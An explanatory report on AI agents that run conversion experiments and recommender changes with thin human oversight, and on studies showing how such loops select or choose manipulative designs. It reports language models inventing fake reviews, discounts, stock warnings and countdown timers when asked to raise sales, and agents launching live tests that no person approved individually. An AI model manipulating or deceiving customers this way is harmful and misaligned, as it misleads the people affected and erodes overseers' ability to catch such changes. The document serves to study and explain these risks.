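# AI agents that run conversion experiments and learn to manipulate people

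## Conversion experiments and what counts as manipulation

In a conversion experiment, a company shows users different versions of a page, message or feed and measures which version leads more of them to buy, subscribe or stay. Online businesses have run these experiments for many years, with people writing the versions and deciding which to keep. AI agents, meaning language models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, can now write the versions, show them to users, read the results and start again. The operator, the business that deploys the agent and sets its goal, may never look closely at the winning version. An agent told only to raise sales could therefore end up manipulating customers without anyone having asked it to.

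### A subscription page under test

Suppose an online newspaper asks an agent to raise sign-ups on its subscription page. Each sign-up is a conversion, and the target metric, the number the agent tries to raise, is the conversion rate, or the share of visitors who subscribe. The agent drafts several variants of the page. One explains more clearly what subscribers get. Another adds the line "Only 12 subscriptions left at this price" above the button. The agent then runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns visitors to the existing page or a variant and compares the conversion rates. It keeps the winner, drafts new variants from it and tests again. This cycle is called the experiment loop. The newspaper may also set guardrail metrics, such as complaints or refund requests, and reject any variant that makes them worse. Some systems replace the fixed random split with a contextual bandit, an algorithm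 that uses what is known about each visitor to pick a variant and learns from the response.

Loops of this kind already run on real users. EMARKETER's *How AI-powered experimentation is transforming ecommerce optimization* (2026) describes an agent system that generates, runs and analyses online shop tests by itself. It won all seven of its tests, while a win rate of about 30% is typical. In the *A/B Agent* (2026) system, human experts screen for system-level risks but do not edit the agent's strategies or overrule its assessment of their benefits. *AgentX* (2026) includes a rule against keeping a variant when a guardrail is violated.

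The arithmetic of a single test is short. Say 10,000 visitors see the existing page and 400 subscribe, a rate of 4.0%. Another 10,000 see the page with the stock warning and 460 subscribe, a rate of 4.6%. The difference is 0.6 percentage points, or a relative rise of 15%. Two random groups would differ a little even if the pages were identical, so the analyst also needs the standard error of the difference:

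√(0.040 × 0.960 / 10,000 + 0.046 × 0.954 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0029, or 0.29 percentage points.

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, which here gives a range of 0.04 to 1.16 points. The range barely excludes zero, so by the usual convention the stock warning wins. With 2,000 visitors per page and the same two rates, the range would be about −0.7 to 1.9 points, and the test would have no clear winner.

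The result of this calculation is the same whether the extra 60 people subscribed because they read a better description of the newspaper or because they read a false claim about how many subscriptions were left.

### What makes influence manipulative

Every sales page tries to influence people, so a definition of manipulation has to separate it from ordinary selling. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, distinguish kinds of influence by their effect on a person's decision-making. Persuasion openly offers reasons or incentives and leaves the choice to the person. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one, though the person still understands what is happening. Manipulation interferes with the decision itself, and works only while the person is unaware of the influence or misunderstands it. Their shorter paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019),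 adds that manipulators exploit weaknesses in how people decide, such as the habit of following a crowd.

In conversion experiments, manipulation means influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, in a way they do not notice and could not easily discover. Deception is the most obvious form, but a person can also manipulate someone with true statements. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who tries to keep a traveller off a plane by talking about recent, real crashes.

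Carroll and colleagues also sort the many definitions in the literature by four criteria (incentive, intent, covertness and harm) and find difficulties with each.

An AI system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases the reward it receives in training. One way to look for incentives is to draw a causal diagram with arrows running from the system's decisions, through the world, to its reward. If a path to the reward passes through something in a person, such as a belief or a mood, the system has an incentive to change that belief or mood. In the diagram for the newspaper's agent, the target metric replaces the reward. The wording changes what visitors believe about scarcity, the belief changes how many subscribe, and the subscriptions raise the metric. A system may never discover or act on an incentive, but identifying it is still useful because designers can sometimes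 change it before any bad behaviour appears.

Intent is harder to assess. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends a behaviour if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective, which implies nothing about minds or moral status. One proposal they discuss, from Ashton's work on criminal law, requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and stood to benefit. Checking foresight requires knowing how the system represents the world, which is rarely possible with a language model. But a definition that leaves out intent could include a system that tries things at random and misleads somebody once by accident, which most people would hesitate to call manipulation.

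Carroll and colleagues think a definition of manipulation most likely needs covertness as a criterion. Someone who sees the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, and someone who sees it and does not agree has been coerced. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that hiddenness is too difficult to define, since even a smoker who sees a graphic warning on a cigarette packet does not know the psychology behind it. Susser and colleagues reply that people rely on assumptions that are usually correct. The smoker correctly assumes that a health authority wants to discourage smoking. If alcohol companies had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, that assumption would be false, and the public would rightly feel manipulated on finding out. This answer works well for web pages. Visitors seldom know that they are in an A/B test, but they can safely assume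 that a shop words its pages to sell. They also assume that a stated number of remaining items is real, so a variant that shows a false number is covert in this sense.

Deciding what counts as harm requires value judgements. Under one definition that Carroll and colleagues cite, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. An A/B test supplies part of that comparison, because the control group shows what happens on average without the variant, but only for outcomes the business measures, which may include refunds but not regret. Manipulation may not require harm, however. In an example from Susser and colleagues, friends secretly plant articles about the calories in alcohol where a drinker will see them. The drinker stays sober and is glad of it, but Susser and colleagues still consider this manipulation.

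### When no person intended the effect

Human intent is the criterion most likely to be missing in an experiment loop, and the sources disagree about it. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation proper requires somebody who means the influence to be hidden. Read strictly, this implies that a false stock warning that no one planned would not count as manipulation. But because it is hard to establish what the influencer intended and what went on in the target's head, they turn to "manipulative practices", which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. An operator who lets an agent test scarcity messages without connecting them to real stock is arguably using such a practice, whatever the operator wanted. Carroll and colleagues report that the philosopher Marcia Baron reaches a similar conclusion on different grounds, holding that a manipulator needs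 only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it.

Other definitions do not require human intent. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers manipulation by chatbots "whether intentional or emergent" and judges it by its observable effect on users, because outsiders often cannot tell whether it was intended. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective hidden from the user and does not mention the developer's intent. California's privacy law, as quoted in an ACM slide deck (2023), also considers an interface's effect "regardless of a business's intent".

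The effect-based view fits experiment loops better. Incentive, covertness and harm apply unchanged when no person planned anything, and a regulator or researcher can look for each without establishing anyone's intent. The worry about accidents is also much weaker here. A misleading sentence may get into a variant by chance, but once the variant wins its test and the loop shows it to every visitor, the sentence stays because of its effect on them.

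### Four cases

A true stock warning is not manipulation. If the newspaper really will sell only 12 more subscriptions at the old price, the visitor has a relevant fact to weigh. But if the newspaper releases another 12 every morning, the warning gives a false impression of scarcity even though it is literally true.

If the number is invented, the warning is deceptive, whether a marketer or a model made it up. Some of those who subscribed may be happy with their purchase, which would mean the warning did less harm, but it would still be deceptive.

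When a cancel button is hard to find, some subscribers will look in the usual places, find nothing and conclude that they cannot cancel online. This is manipulation, because the layout has given them a false belief. Others will see what the company is doing but give up because they are tired. They also keep paying, but they are not deceived, so their situation is closer to coercion. An agent could arrive at such a page without trying to hide the button, by testing tidier account menus and keeping the one with the fewest cancellations.

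Careful people disagree about whether a bright button is manipulative. A large orange "Subscribe" button draws the eye, but visitors can see it, guess why it is orange and ignore it. If every alternative stays in plain view, the influence is at most a marginal case of manipulation. Susser and colleagues might judge it more harshly, since they find it plausible that even placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is manipulative, because it works outside awareness. The design becomes clearly objectionable when the colour misrepresents the choice, for example with a vivid button for the annual plan beside a faint grey link for the monthly one. Studies that count colour tricks as deceptive will report more deception than studies that do not.

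### The five families of dark pattern

Designers and regulators use the terms "dark patterns" and "deceptive designs" for interfaces that steer users against their own interests by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them, such as by hiding the cancel button. They had been naming these practices long before agents ran experiments. In *An Ontology of Dark Patterns Knowledge*, Gray, Santos and colleagues (2024) merged the existing academic and regulatory lists into one hierarchy of 65 patterns in five broad families. They focused on each pattern's mechanism rather than the designer's intent, so the scheme also works for pages that no human designed.

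Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) applied it to such pages in *Deception at Scale*. They had language models write the code for parts of online shops, in some conditions with instructions such as maximising the conversion rate, and then labelled the results. The examples below all come from those components.

| Family | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Hides, disguises or delays information that would change the user's decision | A product list shows high ratings but not how many reviews they rest on |
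| Obstruction | Makes a task harder than it needs to be | A shopping cart offers no way to remove an item or reduce the quantity |
| Interface interference | Favours some actions over others through the layout, or makes relevant options hard to find | A membership form collects names and email addresses without explaining their use |
| Forced action | Demands an extra step before the user can go on | A membership sign-up appears after the user fills the cart, with no button to close it |
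| Social engineering | Plays on common biases and social norms | A cancellation screen dwells on the benefits the member will lose |

The families do not correspond exactly to manipulation. Forced action is often visible to the user, who may resent the missing close button without being fooled by it. Stock warnings belong under social engineering, and Gray and colleagues count them only when the claim is misleading or false, which agrees with the first two cases above.

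### Selected and chosen manipulation

Emergent manipulation is manipulation that nobody requested and that appears because it raises the target metric. It can arise whether or not the process involves a model that could recognize the manipulation, and this affects how people might detect or prevent it.

Suppose the newspaper's agent has no access to sales data and writes "Only 12 subscriptions left" because pages of this type often carry such a line. The line wins the test and goes live without the agent or any employee checking it or recognising it as false. This is selected manipulation, which survives testing although no person or model recognised it as manipulation. Now suppose the agent has retrieved a record showing no limit on subscriptions but writes the line anyway. This is chosen manipulation, in which the model picks a variant while having the information to know that it misleads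 people.

Ashton's requirement of foresight separates the two fairly well, since only the agent with the sales data could have foreseen that it would deceive anyone. Carroll and colleagues take a looser test from work by Kenton and others, which a system passes if it would change its behaviour were its actions to have different effects on the world. An experiment loop passes even when no part of it has understood anything, because it would drop false warnings if they stopped raising sign-ups. So a loop can pursue misleading designs as persistently as a deliberate manipulator without containing any plan to deceive.

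The two kinds of manipulation also require different evidence. To show chosen manipulation, an investigator has to establish what information the model had when it wrote the variant, for instance from logs of the records it opened. With selected manipulation, those logs may show nothing wrong, so the investigator has to compare the winning page with the facts. An instruction never to mislead customers can help when the agent has the sales record, but it helps much less when the agent cannot tell that the sentence is false.

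Concern about this as a large-scale risk rests mostly on reach. If ten million people saw the newspaper's winning page, a rise of 0.6 percentage points would mean about 60,000 extra subscribers. If the page used an invented stock limit, most of them would have paid because of a false statement. Susser and colleagues point out that the largest platforms have billions of users and can tailor their influence to each person's weaknesses. They consider interference with political decisions more serious than interference with purchases. Oversight also gets harder as the number of versions grows. Carroll and colleagues cite legal scholar Lauren Willis's warning that firms that personalise heavily may be unable to monitor every version they show, or to recover it afterwards. They argue for precaution because, without an agreed definition of manipulation or reliable ways to measure it, nobody can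 rule out that AI systems are learning to manipulate people unintentionally.

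## How an AI agent runs the experiments

The newspaper's agent handled every step of the experiment loop alone. Real systems split these steps between software and people, which matters because a person who approves a change may notice that it is misleading. Companies began automating the loop years before language models could write a web page, and looking at the older method first makes it easier to see what the new systems add.

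### Breeding web pages in 2016

Online shops began using Ascend, a product from Sentient Technologies, in September 2016. In *Conversion Rate Optimization through Evolutionary Computation* (2017), Miikkulainen, Iscoe and colleagues explain how it bred pages by a method modelled on natural selection.

A designer lists the page elements that can change, such as the headline, the button colour and the order of the content, and gives each one several possible values. Ascend represents every page as a genome, a string of digits that records which value each element takes. If the button can be green, white or blue, its colour gets three digits, and white is 010. Ascend joins the strings for all the elements to form the genome of the whole page.

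Ascend starts with a generation of pages that each differ from the existing page in one element, because pages assembled at random would mostly convert badly and the customer usually pays for the visitors. It shows each page to a modest number of people, such as 2,000, and uses the share who convert as the page's fitness. It then picks parents at random but favours the fitter pages (selection), and makes new pages by combining elements from two parents (crossover) and occasionally changing an element at random (mutation). From *n* pages it breeds another *n*, tests all of them and keeps the best *n*. Surviving pages collect more visitors in each generation, so the estimates of their conversion rates improve. No single comparison has to reach statistical significance during this process.

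The published case study concerns a site that connects people with online education programmes. Its designers supplied nine elements with two to nine values each, which gave 381,024 possible pages. Showing each one to 2,000 people would have taken about 762 million visits. Ascend tested 111 pages in four generations, using 599,008 user interactions over 60 days. The existing page, which people had already optimised with standard tools, converted 5.61% of visitors, and the best evolved page converted an estimated 8.22%, a relative rise of 46.6%. The estimate for a winning page tends to be too high, because a page can come top partly by luck. Miikkulainen and colleagues therefore ran a separate A/B test on the three best pages with about 6,500 interactions. In that test, the best page gained 43.5%, so luck had contributed little.

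The winning pages had bright backgrounds, a white button with black text, and labels such as "Get Started" where the original had "Request Info". In *Creative AI Through Evolutionary Computation* (Miikkulainen, 2020), one of Ascend's developers recalls that Ascend produced brash designs so often that the site's designers called it "the ugly widget generator". Ascend selected pages only by their conversion rate. A loud button doesn't deceive visitors, but the same process would have kept a deceptive element if it raised the conversion rate.

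Ascend could only combine values that human designers had supplied, so an invented stock limit could have reached a page only if somebody had typed it in. A cautious manager could have read the whole list before the test began. Combinations were harder to foresee, since a vivid button for the annual plan and a faint grey link for the monthly one might each look harmless on a list, but designers could rule out particular combinations in advance. They also tended to keep their lists short, which Miikkulainen and colleagues regard as the product's main limitation in practice.

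A language model can write a sentence, a block of code or a scoring formula that nobody listed beforehand. Because there is no fixed list of variants to check in advance, a reviewer who wants to catch a misleading one has to look at each proposal as it arrives.

### Changing rankings and changing pages

The best-documented systems of 2026 work on recommenders rather than writing pages. A recommender is the software that decides which videos, posts or products each person sees and in what order. Two of these systems, AgentX and A/B Agent, come from the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a third, which runs at YouTube and uses agents built on Google's Gemini models.

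An agent that ranks a feed edits the scoring formula or the model that produces the scores, and users never read anything it writes. It can manipulate them only indirectly, by moving other people's deceptive or compulsive material higher up the feed. An agent that writes pages can make false claims itself. An investigator can check a claim like "Only 12 subscriptions left" against the sales records, but a ranking formula contains no claims to check, and its effects show up only in what rises to the top of people's feeds.

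### Proposing and building a change

In *AgentX*, an engineer starts with a loose goal such as raising watch time. One agent turns the goal into a written brief that lists the objective, forbidden changes and guardrail metrics. It then draws on past experiments, system documentation, user data and research papers to propose up to five ideas at a time. A validation agent checks whether each idea serves the objective, whether engineers have tried it before and whether the system can support it. Before any code is written, an engineer reads the remaining ideas and approves, revises, defers or rejects each one.

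YouTube's system needs less human input at this stage. According to Wang and colleagues, engineers supply an initial research idea, and an "offline agent" takes over. The agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score the results. It uses three specialised prompts, which cover how the ranking model is trained, its structure, and the reward.

The reward is the formula that defines which outcomes count as good when a ranking model is trained. To improve it, the agent first queries the logs of user behaviour for patterns, such as people watching shared videos for longer. It then rewrites the formula and trains a model on the new version. The agent compares the old and new models by measuring how well each one's scores match some behaviour of interest, such as long watches. Comparing their prediction errors would be meaningless because the models predict different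 things. For example, a model that only has to predict clicks will make smaller errors than one that also has to predict satisfaction.

One of the YouTube agent's successful rewrites multiplied the existing reward by a new factor for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The published formula leaves out the details of that signal. YouTube's stated aim is long-term satisfaction, which nobody can observe directly, so the candidate signals are indirect measures such as watch time, survey answers and return visits. A reward that predicts return visits could favour videos people are glad they watched or videos they find hard to stop watching. People at YouTube still choose the business metrics that decide whether a change succeeds, but an agent now writes the reward that the ranking model optimizes. This gives it more control than the newspaper's agent, whose target metric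 stayed fixed.

The next step is building the change, which people now mostly leave to the agent. AgentX writes production code, runs automatic checks on it and hides every new feature behind a switch that is off by default. Kuaishou grades this work with a weighted score, 18% of which drops to zero if a person intervenes at all. This makes sense as a measure of coding reliability, but it also means that the system's developers count a person's involvement at this stage as a defect.

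### Assigning users and judging the result

AgentX's instructions forbid it to create an A/B test, so it must stop and ask a person to create one before it can test anything on the public. It then finds a group of users who are not in any other experiment, sets the parameters for that group, and waits for explicit permission before it widens the rollout.

At YouTube, a second agent, called the "online agent", runs the experiments. Once a day it ranks all the candidates, trains the most promising ones, gives them live traffic and collects the results. It also ends experiments that have dropped down the ranking. Engineers come back to review the final metrics, so a user can be in an experiment that no person approved individually.

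AgentX's evaluation agent gives each test a verdict of "keep", "extend" or "discard". A change qualifies for "keep" if the main metric rises by at least a minimum amount, the rise is statistically significant and the guardrail metrics show no unacceptable damage. The last condition still allows some damage. The system combines several business objectives into a single lifetime-value score, so a gain in one can offset a loss in another. It blocks changes that cause severe deterioration but refers moderate cases to a person, who can approve a profitable change as an exception. Kuaishou argues that strict limits on many noisy metrics would reject good changes by accident. This is a real statistical problem, but the same flexibility would also help a misleading change pass if its gains were large enough.

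### Remembering and proposing again

All three systems keep records so that later proposals build on earlier results. YouTube's two agents share an "Experiment Journal" of past configurations and their scores. AgentX stores the cause of each failure and retrieves it before the next round of ideas. It also revises its own agents' instructions and keeps a revision only if it scores better than the old version on the same tasks.

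*A/B Agent* is built around a memory of past experiments. The system breaks reports of those experiments into separate strategies and files each one in an "experience tree" by business area, scenario, recommender stage and objective. When it receives a request, it retrieves strategies from similar branches and drafts a new one. After the test, it adds the result to a second tree, where each experiment is a child of the one it modified. Comparing an experiment with its parent shows what the modification did, and comparing it with its siblings shows which alternative worked best. The system ranks the results by a score that rewards gains in sales and penalises falls in guardrail metrics. If a branch keeps improving, the agent adjusts its parameters, and if progress stalls, it returns to the experience tree to find a different mechanism.

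The agent can also reuse lessons from one part of the app in another. In two of the three shopping scenarios that Kuaishou studied, the agent retrieved relevant strategies from another scenario for about half of its proposals. This saves effort when the lesson is sound. But a mechanism that won because it misled shoppers would be stored in the same tree as a success, and the agent could propose it wherever it seemed to fit.

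Zhang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *AutoLR*, identify a related fault in the system that the Chinese company NetEase uses for its gaming-community app. When the system accepts a change, that change becomes part of the baseline for every later experiment. If the measured gain was only noise, later experiments still build on it, and the record shows a steady improvement that nobody could reproduce. They call this the "KEEP ratchet". They are concerned with false gains, but the ratchet would also keep a manipulative change in place, because later experiments test new ideas against the baseline and would not necessarily re-examine what is already in it.

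### What the live tests found

Kuaishou ran three copies of AgentX in parallel for three weeks. They produced 374 ideas, of which 106 passed review, 100 went live and 10 did well enough to qualify for full rollout. Even if none of the 100 changes had any effect, the usual statistical threshold would produce two or three apparent gains, so about two of the ten may be noise. The eight changes to the main feed raised time in the app by a combined 0.561%, or about 40 seconds a day for someone who uses it for two hours daily. The other two, in the company's life-service business, brought in over 100 million yuan in annualised revenue.

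The review rejected the other 268 ideas, 64.7% of them because another experiment was already using the parameter they needed to change. Only 1.2% were rejected for a weak hypothesis, a risk to the guardrails or a likely null result. Most rejections therefore concerned whether the platform could run the test, and very few concerned its possible effects on users.

Human engineers still had better ideas on average, with 5.1% of theirs reaching rollout compared with 2.7% of AgentX's. AgentX made up for this by running more experiments. Each copy kept about 12 running at once, compared with 1.5 for an engineer, and produced 3.7 times as much additional app time per week. A person reviewing one copy's work therefore has about eight times as many live experiments to monitor as a person reviewing one engineer's.

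A/B Agent ran five rounds of tests in eight days, each on 10% of live traffic with a control group of the same size. Its final strategy raised the value of cart sales by 4.829% (confidence interval 2.38% to 7.27%). Kuaishou's experts spent 14 days and ten rounds on the same task and reached 2.679% (−0.22% to 5.58%). The agent clearly increased sales, but it is less certain that it beat the experts. If the two tests were independent, the interval for the difference between them would be roughly −1.6 to 5.9 percentage points, which includes zero. Kuaishou reports no repeat test of the winning strategy like the one Sentient ran for its evolved pages.

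Orders rose by only 1.053%, and the interval for that figure includes zero, so the extra sales may have come mostly from people buying more expensive things. The four guardrail metrics were watch time, livestream sales, total platform sales and total platform orders. They don't show whether those buyers were pleased, because none of them measures refunds, complaints or regret.

YouTube's gains were smaller in percentage terms. The new reward formula raised a site-wide metric, which the company does not name, by 0.05%, and a metric for the part of YouTube under test by 0.17%. Both intervals exclude zero. Wang and colleagues found that, on average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the manual launches on the same part of YouTube over the previous six months, as measured by the site-wide metric. The agents ran on the order of a hundred experiments a week, while engineers working by hand run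 one to ten. The language model cost about $20,000 over six months, so expense is unlikely to hold back other companies of this size.

### Agents that rewrite pages and messages

There is much less evidence of agents running the whole loop on pages and messages. Ascend ran it on real customers, but without a language model. Its reported improvements of 10% to 200% across hundreds of interfaces also come from a developer's summary of a commercial product.

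The agent system in EMARKETER's article, which won all seven of its shop tests, is a similar lead. At the typical win rate of 30%, seven straight wins would happen about once in 4,600 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain them. But an agent could reach that record by working on pages with obvious faults or by counting very small gains as wins. The win rate also doesn't show what was on the winning pages.

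*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes hypotheses and another tests them on existing data, controlling for other factors. Applied to sign-up forms, the system concluded that a form with a soft shadow, centred horizontally on the page, would convert 3.8 times as well. In a live test, a large consumer brand then sent half of its page traffic to a version with this design. The new version brought in 15,100 sign-ups, 344% more than the old version's 3,400.

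The effect was large, but the new design may have worked mainly because more people saw the form. The hypothesis came from a finding that forms in page footers convert poorly. The system also supplied only one idea, and the researchers and the brand arranged the test, so there was no loop. Still, the result shows that a page design proposed by an agent can greatly change what real visitors do, in this case without deception.

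A system can also use clicks to adjust the wording of a message directly. *A Reinforcement-Learning-Enhanced LLM Framework for Automated A/B Testing in Personalized Marketing* (2025) describes a framework in which a language model writes marketing text and reinforcement learning tunes the output using feedback from clicks. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system towards whatever earns it reward. Prompts that the framework built around a user's profile and context raised the click-through rate by 7.3% on average.

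### How much people still approve

These systems vary in autonomy more than you would expect from their names. Besides the systems from Kuaishou, YouTube and NetEase, there is an agent at Meta that improves advertising models, described in *Agentic ML Exploration (A-MLE) for Ads Ranking* (Gao, Sunkara and colleagues, 2026). Its reported results come from offline evaluation, with no live users.

| System | What it changes | What the agent does by itself | What people approve or supply |
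|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentX* | Ranking in Kuaishou's main feed and life-service business | Writes the code, configures the test, reads the results | Each idea, the creation of each A/B test, wider rollout, guardrail exceptions |
| *A/B Agent* | Shopping recommendations at Kuaishou | Designs each strategy, reads the results, plans the next round | Experts can stop a strategy over system-level risks |
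| YouTube's system (Wang and colleagues) | Video-ranking models and their rewards | Proposes changes, trains models, starts and ends live tests | The initial research idea and the final metrics |
| AutoLR (Zhang and colleagues) | Feeds in NetEase's gaming app | Everything up to the end of offline testing | Which candidates go to live tests, and full rollout |
| A-MLE (Gao and colleagues) | Advertising models at Meta | The work within each stage | The move from each stage to the next |

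None of these systems takes an idea from conception to every user without human involvement. YouTube's system and A/B Agent come closest. Some companies have automated far less. Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues (2026) report in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* that staff at Meta use their experiment agent mostly to fetch results and that people still make the launch decision. NetEase's engineers describe automating live tests and rollout as their long-term goal.

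The kind of approval matters as much as the number of approvals. An engineer who reads a proposal can ask what it will do to people. In YouTube's final review, engineers instead read a table of final metrics, which shows only that the numbers went up. A/B Agent's experts see each strategy before it goes live, but they screen it only for system-level risks.

### Whether anyone checks for manipulation

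*AgentX*, *A/B Agent* and Wang and colleagues list detailed criteria but report no check for manipulation. In A/B Agent, for example, five judging agents score a strategy for correctness, evidence, completeness, feasibility and novelty. The prompt for YouTube's online agent includes guardrails, but the published version shows only placeholders such as "Metric#3", so outsiders cannot tell whether any of the guardrails protects users.

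One of AgentX's own experiments at Kuaishou came closest to the problem. The agent was trying to raise watch time in the main feed. It proposed five ideas, including one to protect users who respond badly to what they see, and chose another, which was to boost videos that people share, save or replay after watching. It multiplied each video's existing score by (1 + *βP*), where *P* measures this later activity and *β* sets the size of the boost. Kuaishou's "user watch time" measure rose by 0.021%, too little to distinguish from chance. The evaluation agent noted that the formula boosted all videos with high activity, including "bait-like" ones that people share for reasons other than quality.

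For the second round, the agent replaced *P* with max(*P* − *τ*, 0), which gives no boost to videos whose activity falls below a threshold *τ*. It also adjusted the boost to how active each user was and started from a score based on viewing time. User watch time rose by 0.071%, and the guardrail metrics for user experience stayed stable.

Kuaishou describes the threshold as a quality gate, but the formula filters videos by the same activity score as before. With a threshold of 0.3, a good video that scores 0.2 gets no boost, while a bait video that scores 0.9 still gets a boost of 0.6. The agent had noticed the bait because of noise in the results, and it judged the fix by watch time and the guardrails. Kuaishou gives no figure for how much bait the feed showed before or after the change.

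## Deceptive designs in what models first propose

An experiment loop can keep a deceptive variant only if something proposes one. Few published accounts describe agents that write pages for live tests, but several research groups have asked language models for shop pages and examined the results. Their findings suggest how many deceptive variants would enter a loop before any customer saw them.

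### An audit of 1,080 shop components

The largest study is *Deception at Scale*, which also supplied the earlier examples of the five families of dark pattern. Chen and colleagues asked four models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1, Grok 3 Beta and Gemini 2.5 Pro) to write the code for 15 common components of an online shop, such as a search bar, a sales banner and a membership cancellation form. The baseline prompt gave no goal. A second prompt listed business targets, such as larger orders and more returning visitors, and a third listed user interests, mostly principles of usability. Each model wrote every component six times under each prompt, and designers annotated all 1,080 results.

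At least one deceptive design appeared in 55.8% of the components, and two or more appeared in 30.6%. The baseline rate was 52.5%. Listing business targets raised it by 15.8 percentage points to 68.3%, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Listing user interests lowered it by 5.8 points to 46.7%, which could be due to chance. The newspaper's agent, whose only instruction is to raise sign-ups, is closest to the business condition.

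Business targets also led the models to put more deceptive designs into each component. The annotators counted 504 instances under the prompt with business targets, compared with 294 at baseline. Of the 210 extra instances, 175 were interface interference, which mostly means steering people through layout and colour, and 31 were social engineering, which includes false urgency.

The models differed less than the prompts did. DeepSeek-V3 had the lowest rate at 46.3%, followed by GPT-4.1 at 55.9%, Grok 3 Beta at 60.4% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 60.7%. Only the differences between DeepSeek and Grok and between DeepSeek and Gemini were statistically significant. Chen and colleagues note that the two reasoning models, Grok and Gemini, had the highest rates, and suggest that reasoning may help a model refine a deceptive strategy. Four models are too few to show this, and much of what the annotators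 counted, such as a brightly coloured button, doesn't require elaborate reasoning.

The type of component mattered much more. Sales banners were deceptive most often, followed by membership sign-up, membership cancellation and account creation, while order tracking and search rarely were. *Hidden Darkness in LLM-Generated Designs* (2025), an earlier version of the study, had a similar ranking, with dark patterns in 92% of newsletter sign-ups and 88% of discount offers. Companies that test for conversions are likely to work on banners and sign-up forms far more than on search bars, so an average over all 15 components probably understates how often an experiment agent's pages would be deceptive.

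### What the annotators counted

The coding scheme behind the 55.8% rate covers much more than lying, so the rate does not mean that models lie to customers more than half the time. The annotators recorded 226 manipulative uses of colour and 114 cases of missing information, together about a third of all instances. Many of the colour cases resemble the bright "Subscribe" button discussed earlier, which is marginal at most. A sign-up form with no privacy note does leave out something people may want to know, but the annotators saw each component by itself, and a finished site might link to the privacy policy just below the form.

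A false countdown is worse than either, because it tells shoppers something untrue to hurry them. The 2025 version gives enough detail to estimate how common such claims were. It covered 312 components from four older models, and 115 of them (37%) contained a dark pattern. The most frequent problems were 41 missing close buttons and 24 sign-up forms without terms or a privacy policy, and annotators also found 19 limited-time messages with no stated deadline and 10 countdown timers. They put only five components in the category "deceptive", which included designs such as a gift-wrapping option with no price that shoppers might take to be free. Even if every timer and limited-time message were false, adding them to those five would give at most 34 components, or 11% of the total. Counting only these kinds of designs would also reduce the 2026 figure, but the reduction could be larger or smaller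 because the two versions used different models and coding schemes.

It is also unclear what "false" means for a page with no shop behind it. In the 2025 version, Chen and colleagues told the models to imitate real shopping sites and avoid general placeholder text, so the models had to make up offers and prices. A made-up countdown misleads nobody until an operator publishes it without a real deadline. But an automated loop may publish the page next, and a timer that won its test without anyone checking the deadline would be selected manipulation.

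Another difficulty is that the annotators in the 2026 study used the models' explanations of their design choices as evidence. Chen and colleagues say that many of the deceptive designs came to light in these explanations rather than in the code alone. An explanation can reveal a purpose that a screenshot would not, for example when a model justifies a vivid button as promoting a "beneficial action" that mainly benefits the shop. But the explanations are not always accurate. *Design Theater* (Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated reasoning of five design tools, including ChatGPT and Claude, with the 120 interfaces they produced. About 25% of the stated design choices were missing from the interface, rising to 34% for choices about function. The paper did not cover dark patterns, but if the shop components had a similar gap, some of the deceptive designs in the audit existed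 only in the explanation.

The audit could also have missed some deception. The components were static, so a pop-up that returns every time someone closes it would not show up. Fake customer endorsements did not appear either, probably because a single search bar or shopping cart has no place for them.

### Asking twice for more sales

Endorsements did appear when people asked for whole pages. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out*, Krauß, McGill and colleagues (2024) recruited 20 people with some programming knowledge to build pages for an invented shoe shop using ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o. Half made a product catalogue and half made a checkout page with a newsletter sign-up. Each participant asked for a working page, then twice requested changes to increase sales or sign-ups.

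Only six of the 20 first drafts contained any dark patterns, but all 20 final pages did, with an average of five and a maximum of nine. The final pages included 18 discounts, 11 testimonials, 11 limited-time messages and seven low-stock warnings, none of which appeared in the first drafts. ChatGPT invented the facts behind all of them. On one page, it advised the participant to change the reviews to match real customer feedback "if available".

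The participants' two follow-up requests resemble an experiment loop without any measurement. Telling ChatGPT that the page should sell more was enough to move it from mostly clean drafts to pages full of invented claims. In a real loop, the model would receive this kind of message after every disappointing test, and the testing itself would add to the effect.

Krauß and colleagues describe the requests as neutral, by which they mean that the requests named no design element, gave no design instruction and avoided words such as "force". They discarded submissions that broke these rules. Some of the remaining requests still encouraged persuasive design fairly strongly, including one for changes that would make people "more tempted to sign up". The coding of deceptive designs was broad here too, since it included placing the shop's own shoe first on the page. But fake discounts and reviews,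 which are deceptive by any standard, were among the most common patterns.

The result was weaker for two other models. Krauß and colleagues gave the requests from five of the conversations to Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's final pages each contained two to six dark patterns and Gemini's contained zero to two, compared with one to nine in the ChatGPT originals. Gemini sometimes described a change without making it, which probably lowered its count.

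Seventeen of the 20 participants were satisfied or very satisfied with the page ChatGPT generated for them, and only four criticised it on moral grounds, for example for fake reviews or false urgency. ChatGPT's only real caution was that the shop should handle a pre-ticked newsletter box carefully "to avoid negative reactions". The participants knew that the shop was imaginary and may have been less careful than they would be at work. Still, 17 of them thought that whoever wrote the prompts, in this case themselves, was responsible for the page's effects.

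### Prompts that reduce or remove deceptive designs

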